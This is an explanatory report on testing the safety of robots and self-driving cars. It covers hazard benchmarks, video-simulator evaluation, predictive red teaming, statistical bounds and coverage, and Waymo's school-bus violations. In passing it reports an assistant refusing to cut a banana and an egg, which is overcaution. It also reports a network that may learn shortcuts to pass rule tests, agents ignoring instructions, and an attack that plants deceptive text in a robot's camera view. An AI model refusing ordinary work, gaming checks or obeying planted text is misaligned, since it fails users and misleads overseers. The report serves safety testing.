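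The user's instruction can also supply properties. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes LIMP, which translates an instruction into explicit constraints and a map of the objects mentioned, so that a person can inspect how the robot interpreted the instruction. For example, a user might tell a robot to take a book to the sofa and avoid a certain area on the way. This works for constraints that people state, but few users would think to add that the book mustn't go on a lit candle.

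### Recognising danger and avoiding it

A model can correctly describe a hazard and still control a robot badly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews several tests of robots' actions. SafeVLA-Bench runs policies (programs that choose a robot's movements) in simulation and uses a program to check the runs against temporal-logic rules. Policies that completed over 90% of their tabletop tasks were still unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen environment, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule, so counting only completed tasks would have missed those violations.

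These figures compare safety with task success, not with hazard recognition. SafeHarness, another study in the same review, comes closer to comparing safety with hazard recognition. Its AI agents were told to avoid obstacles but, without additional controls, still displaced them in most runs. Ignorance of the rule doesn't explain these failures, because it was in the agents' instructions.

In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to screen a robot's movements before they happen, reject bad ones, and have the robot's policy generate new ones. The network classified 95% of movements correctly on a separate test set, but in closed-loop simulation it raised the average success rate only from 30.8% to 37.6%.

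One reason is that errors accumulate. At 95% accuracy per decision, 20 independent decisions have a 36% chance of all being correct. Rejecting a bad movement also helps little if the policy can't generate a better one. A second learned model, which estimates how well a task will go, labeled the movements as good or bad, so the study doesn't measure harm directly.

None of these studies ran both a picture test and a closed-loop safety test on the same models, so they can't show how strongly one score predicts the other. A high picture score is a weak reason for confidence, but a low one is probably a good reason for concern, since a model that can't tell that a box is too heavy may well try to lift it.

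*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) distinguishes closed-loop tests in which the command itself is dangerous from those in which a hazard develops during a harmless task. Refusing is often the right answer in the first kind, such as SafeAgentBench, but in the second, such as IS-Bench, the robot has to deal with the hazard and finish the job. If a pan overheats while the robot is cooking, for example, standing still could start a fire.

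In Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the company's newest planning model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's undated page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Playing out the danger on video

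Testing dangerous behaviour on a real robot can damage the robot or hurt someone, and building a simulator with accurate laptops, liquids and knives takes a long time. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, uses a video generator instead. The team trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings to predict what four cameras would show after a given sequence of robot movements. The test runs in a closed loop, in which the policy chooses a movement, Veo generates the resulting images, and the policy uses them to choose its next movement.

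To check the predictions, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks. It also changed the scenes by adding coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects. The team made the first image with an image editor, then set up matching scenes on real tables.

For the best policy, Veo ranked the types of change by difficulty almost correctly. Changing the object to be moved reduced success the most, followed by changing the background and then adding toys. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it is based on only a few conditions.

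The team also measured ranking error with *mean maximum rank violation*. For each condition, this metric looks at the other conditions that Veo ranked in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest difference in real success rate. It then averages these differences across all conditions. The result was 0.06, or six percentage points. Veo also predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved, so it is better for comparing conditions or policies than for estimating how often a robot will succeed.

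For the safety tests, an automated process generated scenes and requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only those in which the scene contained a hazard, the safe action depended on both the image and the request, and something was ambiguous. For example, "Pick up the bottle" qualifies if there are several bottles and one is unsafe to handle. The team left out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on electronics, because a separate filter can block those before the robot moves.

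The team reproduced examples of the unsafe behaviour on real robots, which shows that those failures weren't just errors by the video generator. But a tester can't estimate from selected examples what share of the predicted dangers are real, or how many real dangers the videos miss. The correlation of 0.86 can't be used to estimate these either, because it concerns success at ordinary tasks.

Sun and colleagues warn that a generated video can also make a failed action look successful. The video contains no force measurements, so a tester can check whether a knife points at someone but not whether a gripper presses too hard. The main trials lasted only eight seconds each, which is too short for many hazards, such as a cloth left near a hot stove, to cause visible harm.

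### Predicting failure from the first image

*Red teaming* means looking for ways to make a system fail. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) does this for robot arms without generating a whole run. Its method, RoboART, edits images from the start of ordinary runs, for example by changing the lighting or adding a person. It then measures how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy, using distances between embeddings from the policy's own network.

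The program sets the limit for "unfamiliar" so that the share of ordinary images above it matches the policy's normal failure rate. It then predicts:

success rate ≈ 1 − share of edited images above the limit

Suppose a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time. The program sets the limit so that 35% of ordinary images exceed it. If 90% of images with a higher table exceed the same limit, the program predicts a 10% success rate.

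The group compared its predictions with more than 500 real trials under 12 conditions. Predicted and real success differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. An error of 19 points is large for a policy whose normal success rate is around 65%, but the method can still show which conditions to test first. Additional training on data from the three conditions with the worst predictions raised success in those conditions two- to sevenfold.

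Testers shouldn't treat a change in success rate as a measure of danger. In one result, changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut a policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. Someone trying to improve performance would focus on the table, but the person matters more to a safety tester, because a robot that succeeds just as often with someone within reach may not be taking any account of them.

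*Embodied red teaming*, which Majumdar and colleagues discuss as related work, varies the instruction instead of the scene to find wordings that make a policy fail. It has run only in simulation, so its results have not been compared with real outcomes. The Veo study included similar variations in its real trials, such as spelling mistakes, Spanish instructions and vaguer descriptions of the objects. Other testers look for deliberate attacks, such as CHAI, which *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes as placing deceptive text where a robot's camera will see it.

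### Who decides what is unsafe in a home?

Sermanet and colleagues say a robot's constitution has to fit local laws, cultures and workplaces, so they don't recommend one for every robot. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever people are near, while a hospital may need them to keep working. They also argue that people should review and edit the generated rules and have the final say.

In a live demonstration, an assistant checking instructions against a constitution objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile, and to cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. The first objection is a plain mistake, but the researchers call the second a moral judgement that people disagree about.

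"People have the final say" is harder to apply in a home, because the person giving the orders may not be the person at risk. An owner might want the robot to work quickly around a visiting child. Majority voting doesn't fully solve this. For its videos, ASIMOV-2.0 required 60% of raters to agree, or three out of five, so two raters who see a danger can be outvoted even if they are the only ones who have lived with a toddler or a severe allergy.

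*ARC* (2026) makes the related objection that the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests a model but doesn't address what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. One sensible way to divide responsibility would be for standards bodies to set physical limits such as contact force, manufacturers to rule out acts that are dangerous in almost any home, and households to add restrictions but not remove any. There would still be disputes over which acts manufacturers should rule out.

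For now, whoever deploys the model bears much of the responsibility. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. That arguably includes the work of a kitchen robot that handles knives.

### One model family as author, artist and judge

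In the first ASIMOV benchmark, Gemini proposed the dangerous edits and wrote the instructions and many of the rules. Google's Imagen generated the scenes, and Gemini was then tested on the benchmark. In the Veo study, Google models edited the scenes, filtered them, controlled the robot and generated the outcome. If all these models miss the same hazard, it will not appear in any scene, and the gap will not be visible in the scores.

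Suppose homes contain 100 equally important kinds of hazard, and a model family has learned about only 90 of them. It scores 95% on questions it generates about those 90. If it always misses the other ten, it recognises only 85.5% of the hazards. Human labelling can correct wrong answers but doesn't add questions about the ten missing kinds.

The hospital reports help because they include real accidents that a model might leave out. But they record injuries from human activities, and a robot may cause other kinds, such as crushing a hand it has mistaken for an object. ARGOS also reduces the overlap by using a DeepSeek model to write the hazards and a Google model and people to judge them, although the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

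Gemini showed little sign of an advantage on the hospital questions it generated for the first benchmark, since GPT-4 Turbo scored about one point higher. It may have had one on the videos in ASIMOV-2.0, which Google's Veo 3 generated. Accuracy at recognising risks was 27 percentage points lower on these videos than on written scenarios for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5, but only modestly lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini may have been better at understanding video, or videos from a related model may have been easier for it to interpret. Testing the same models on real footage, or on videos from another company's generator, would help separate the two explanations.

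## What does a passed test campaign show?

Before release, a team hopes to have software that passes every test. The value of that result depends on how the team chose the test runs and what happened in them.

### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction *p* of all runs. The probability that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

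(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on what each run contains. If each run is 30 seconds of ordinary driving, 3,000 runs add up to 25 hours, and the system could still fail as often as once every eight hours or so. If each run is an encounter that happens once in 100 hours of driving, the system could fail in such encounters at most once per 100,000 hours. Testing selected scenarios is therefore much more efficient, but the result covers only those scenarios, and the tester has to know how often they occur. With ordinary driving alone, a team would need about 20 million hours without a failure to show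 that its system matches the human rate in BMW's illustrative calculation, which is one severe or fatal injury in 6.7 million hours.

The bound also applies only to the mix of scenarios the tester sampled. If 1% of the 3,000 runs take place at night, the failure rate at night could be almost 10%, because only 30 runs tested it. A robot that spends half its time at night could then fail in about 5% of its runs. The bound assumes that the runs are independent. If a tester runs 100 street layouts 30 times each, with almost no variation between repeats, the evidence is closer to that from 100 runs than from 3,000, and the bound rises to about 3%. If the checker overlooks half of all violations, the true limit is twice the calculated one.

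A new software version needs new evidence, as the retraining of TaxiNet showed. A pass is also weaker evidence when it follows repeated attempts. If every version fails in 0.1% of runs, each has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs by luck. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is about 64%. A team that expects to need 20 attempts can correct for this by requiring about 6,000 runs without a failure each time. Rerunning the same 3,000 scenarios after every fix weakens the evidence further, because the developers will have fixed exactly those cases.

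### When a search finds nothing

The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to falsification or any other search that uses earlier results to choose the next run, because those runs aren't independent and don't follow the mix of situations that the robot will meet. A search that finds no failures in 3,000 attempts could be stronger or much weaker evidence than 3,000 random runs without a failure, and we can't tell which from the number of attempts alone.

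Suppose a car always fails when the sun is low and straight ahead, which happens in 1% of encounters. Among 3,000 random runs, about 30 would have a low sun, so the tester would almost certainly discover the problem. A search that starts with 50 random runs has a 61% chance of including none with a low sun. If the robustness value falls as speed rises, the search may then spend its other 2,950 runs on fast driving in good light and finish without a failure or any sign that a low sun is a problem.

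A tester can get a guarantee from selected runs only by adding an assumption. Suppose the robustness value can't change by more than 0.5 metres when the car's speed changes by 1 km/h or less. If the tester tries every other whole-number speed in km/h and finds a margin above 0.5 metres each time, no speed in between can cause a violation. This kind of assumption is hard to defend for learned perception, because the robustness value can change abruptly.

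Planting faults for a search to find is a more practical way to measure how good the search is. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check on run-time monitors for a robot arm that grasps space debris. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, injected faults into the system and confirmed that the monitors could detect them. If a search finds all of 20 planted faults, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it would find at least 86% of faults of the same kind. Real faults may be harder to find than those the testers thought to plant.

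The simplest remedy is to end each search with a batch of random runs and calculate the bound from that batch alone. Importance sampling can also estimate a failure rate from selected runs if the tester knows the probability with which the program selected each one.

### Passes in which nothing happened

Random runs have a different weakness, in that many never test the property. A car whose network can't recognise stop signs still passes vacuously on a route without any. If only 60 of 3,000 clean runs include a stop sign, only those 60 provide evidence about stop signs, and the bound is about 5% instead of 0.1%.

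To detect this, the monitor can count how often the condition before the arrow in the formula becomes true, and the tester can use that count as *n*. Counting the routes with a stop sign isn't enough, because a run may start with the car already in a lane that a sign controls. The condition then never becomes true for that sign, and the car can drive past it without stopping and still pass the test.

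A car can pass the test by stopping for the wrong reason. If a lorry ahead stops at the line, the car behind it has to stop too, which satisfies the formula even if the network never detected the sign. Rerunning the scenario without the lorry would show whether the network detects the sign.

### Counting the situations that a test set reaches

Counting how often one condition occurs is a simple form of *coverage*, a measure of how much of a defined space of situations a test set has exercised. S3C (Spatial Semantic Scene Coverage), which the Virginia group introduced in 2024, extends the idea to whole scenes. Toledo describes how it works:

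1. A program turns each image into a scene graph.
2. It simplifies the graph to keep only what the tester considers important. For example, it can remove the numbers that distinguish one car from another, so that "car 0 in the left lane" and "car 7 in the left lane" become the same.
3. It puts graphs with identical structure into one class. Comparing every pair would take too long, so it first sorts the graphs by simple features, such as how many nodes they have, and compares only those that match.
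4. It counts the classes that the images reach. If the number of possible classes is known, it divides by that number to get a percentage.

The second step, called *abstraction*, determines what counts as a different situation. The group tried several abstractions on 46,006 images from the CARLA simulator. One that keeps objects, lanes and relations sorted the images into 9,532 classes. The largest class, an empty single-lane road, contained a quarter of the images, and the six largest classes, all of them empty roads, contained almost half. A network could therefore get almost half of the images right without dealing with another vehicle. Another 6,450 images were each the only member of their class.

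To check whether the classes are related to failures, the group trained a network on 80% of the images to copy the steering of CARLA's autopilot. They counted a steering error of more than five degrees as a failure, and the network failed on 362 of the 9,197 test images. The table shows how many new failures were in classes with no training images. A failure is new if the network had not failed in the same class during training.

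| What the abstraction keeps | Classes | New failures in classes not reached in training |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of object only | 305 | 2.9% |
| Objects and relations | 8,821 | 47% (100 of 215) |
| Objects, lanes and relations | 9,532 | 38% (101 of 263) |
| Objects and road layout in 2.5-metre pieces | 22,987 | 63% |

A list of the objects in an image is therefore nearly useless for predicting new failures, and information about where they are helps a great deal. But finer abstractions have a built-in advantage. If every image had its own class, every new failure would be in an unreached class, and the score would be 100%. The most detailed abstraction in the table is fairly close to that, averaging two images per class. Its typical graph also has 131 nodes, compared with 16 for the version with lanes and relations, so a person would struggle to see what distinguishes one class from another.

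The 38% also overstates how well the classes predict failures, because it leaves out 99 failures in classes where the network had already failed in training. Of all 362 failures, 101 (28%) were in unreached classes. If the group split the images at random, at least 14% of the test images would be in unreached classes, because 14% of all images are the only members of their class. On that assumption, an image from an unreached class was a little over twice as likely to fail as one from a reached class. This is useful for deciding which data to collect next, but 72% of the failures were in classes that the training images had covered.

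LESS Lab reports that S3C outperforms existing techniques, but its advantage over PhysCov, the group's earlier measure based on what a car can physically reach, is small. A finer version of PhysCov put 119 of 343 new failures (35%) in unreached classes. S3C put a slightly higher share (38%) in unreached classes, but a smaller number of failures.

S3C is more convincing as a way to find what a test set lacks. A tester can state a condition, work out how many different scenes satisfy it, and count how many of these appear in the data. For the condition "there is a car in the next lane to the left", a graph with five distance bands, each empty or occupied, gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. One has no car, so 31 satisfy the condition.

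| Condition | Possible scenes | Scenes reached |
|---|---|---|
| A car in the next lane to the left | 31 | 26 (84%) |
| A truck ahead | 242 | 20 (8%) |
| A vehicle very close ahead, and the next lane to the left empty | 24 | 0 |

The last row describes a car that may have to change lanes to avoid a crash. None of the 46,006 images shows this situation. Two of the four simulated towns have no left lane, and CARLA's autopilot rarely gets close to the vehicle ahead. Driving more routes with the same autopilot would probably add very few such scenes, so the tester has to create them deliberately.

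These counts used the simulator's own records. With real images, errors in the graphs can inflate coverage, because a misplaced car can create a class that never occurred on the street. The group compared 15 of RoadScene2Vec's graphs with one researcher's reading of the camera images, and only nine matched exactly.

### What full coverage leaves out

A test set could reach every class and still miss many dangerous situations. The graphs in this study describe objects and road layout but not light or weather, so the same street at noon and at midnight belongs to one class. A tester could cover all the classes in daylight and not discover that the network fails at dusk. Neither the aircraft shadow that led to errors in TaxiNet nor the orange paint on the vehicle that hid the traffic cones in the VerifAI study would change such a graph.

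Testers can add some of these features to the graph, but the number of classes grows quickly. Four levels of light and four kinds of weather would turn 9,532 classes into as many as 152,512. Texture is harder to add, because nobody has a list of the surface patterns that confuse a particular network. Anything without a node in the graph can't affect the count. The simulated traffic in this study consisted of cars and trucks, so reaching every class of it would not test how the network handles pedestrians.

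A class also counts as covered after a single image. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1% in each of the 9,532 classes, a tester would need 3,000 runs without a failure per class, or about 29 million in total. Few teams could run that many. A more realistic plan is to use coverage to find empty classes and concentrate the repeated runs on the highest-risk scenarios.

### Training on the rule and then testing it

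A team that knows which rules it will be tested on can also train for them. The Virginia group's method for this, T4PC (Training for Property Conformance), adds a penalty for each rule to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ₁ × violation of rule 1 + λ₂ × violation of rule 2 + …

The violation is the distance between the network's output and the nearest output that the rule allows. The weights λ start at zero and increase after each pass through the data while the network still breaks the rule. If the recorded driving itself breaks a rule for an image, the program ignores the ordinary loss for that image.

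The group first trained a steering and acceleration network on one rule at a time and tested it on images from a town it hadn't seen. Violations of four rules about braking and accelerating fell by 34% to 80%. Violations of a ban on steering right in the rightmost lane fell from 5,912 to zero.

That perfect score shows how a network can learn a badly written rule. Outside junctions, the rule limits right steering to about five degrees. A good driver has to steer further than that on a tight right-hand bend, so T4PC discards the driver's example. The network's overall accuracy hardly changed on average, so such bends were probably rare in the data, though they are more common on some roads.

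The group also retrained TCP, one of the driving systems from the SGSM study, on two stop-sign rules, then ran it in closed loop on ten routes. Stop-sign infractions fell by 38% on average. With the shortest training, for example, they fell from 0.98 to 0.54 per run over 250 runs. But the same cars got stuck an average of 0.09 times per run, compared with none before.

The wording of the rules may be responsible. T4PC can't use rules about the order of events, so the group replaced "stop before passing the sign" with two rules about single moments. One requires a moving car within ten metres of the sign to brake. The other requires a stationary car there to accelerate if the road ahead is clear. Neither rule depends on whether the car has already stopped, so the braking rule applies again as soon as the car sets off.

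After this training, a stop-sign test still measures how often the car runs stop signs, as long as the scenarios are new. The group kept its ten test routes out of training and used CARLA's own infraction count instead of the formulas it had trained on, so the 38% is credible for those routes.

Once a network has been trained on the rule a test checks, passing the test is much weaker evidence of good perception in general. Before that training, a car that stopped at stop signs probably did so because its network recognised them, so a pass was mild evidence of good perception. Afterwards, the network may have learned a shortcut, such as braking at any junction that looks like the ones where signs usually stand. Testers can look for shortcuts by separating the sign from its usual surroundings, for example by using a stop sign halfway along a street, or a similar junction without one. They can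 also leave some rules out of training, such as giving way to the vehicle that arrived first, and use those as an independent check.

### Robotaxis and school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. Waymo's driverless taxis broke this unusually clear rule repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

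In December, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles, explaining the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November "following successful validation". It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

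By January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* had reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the fix. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. This doesn't show that the fix made the cars worse, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix was almost a year.

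The documents don't establish how far perception was the cause. Waymo attributes the recalled fault to prediction and the priority logic, and a car that yields to a school bus has evidently detected it. Perception's role is less clear in a later case. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

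The question suggests that the car's own perception hadn't determined whether the signals were active, but the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the car sent it and leaves the cause open. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo also met the school district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". That would fit a problem with recognising the signals, but it doesn't prove one. NHTSA's new inquiry is meant to identify the causes of the incidents that occurred after the fix.

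There may have been more than one cause from the start. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine illegal passes since May 2025, three months before the August release. Waymo's recall report refers to "increased rates" of such events that autumn, which implies some had happened earlier. A validation that checked only the priority logic could have succeeded while another fault remained. The recall report doesn't describe the scenarios Waymo used, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

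The choice of formula also matters here. A tester might copy the stop-sign rule and put "school bus" in place of "stop sign". The car of 12 January would have passed that test, because it did stop before it drove past the bus. The law also requires the car to stay there:

G((busActive ∧ isStopped ∧ X busActive) → X isStopped)

If the car is stationary in one frame and the bus is still signalling in the next, the car must still be stationary in that next frame. The tester needs both this rule and one that requires the car to stop in the first place.

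Even a large campaign with the right formula could have missed a rare fault. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 3,000 a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce three illegal passes a week, and a campaign would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out that rate. Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. This may be true, and in the January incident five other vehicles passed the same bus. But comparing the two requires the number of encounters for each, which the published counts of violations don't include.

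### What standards and regulators ask for

Under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a breakdown, developers decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, derive validation targets from that decision, and provide evidence about both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The standard doesn't set a required number of clean runs. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence. Under both standards, a developer with a clean campaign still has to explain why the scenarios and the number of runs are sufficient for the claim.

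The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles are unusual in giving a numerical guide, an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/*n* bound, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of representative driving without a death to show directly that it meets this limit. Testing dangerous scenarios separately would reduce the hours needed, provided that the figures for how often those scenarios occur are right.

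The United Nations' rules give an outside authority a larger role. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety work with physical tests of situations that include cut-ins and stationary obstacles. The UN's more general assessment method for automated driving uses a catalogue of scenarios, simulation, track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring in service. Because of the simulation-to-reality gap, a manufacturer that relies on simulation has to show that its simulator is credible for the purpose.

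In-service monitoring revealed the first known case of Waymo's recalled fault on 22 September 2025, a few days after the software went into wide use. In Austin, school bus cameras recorded further violations after the fix.
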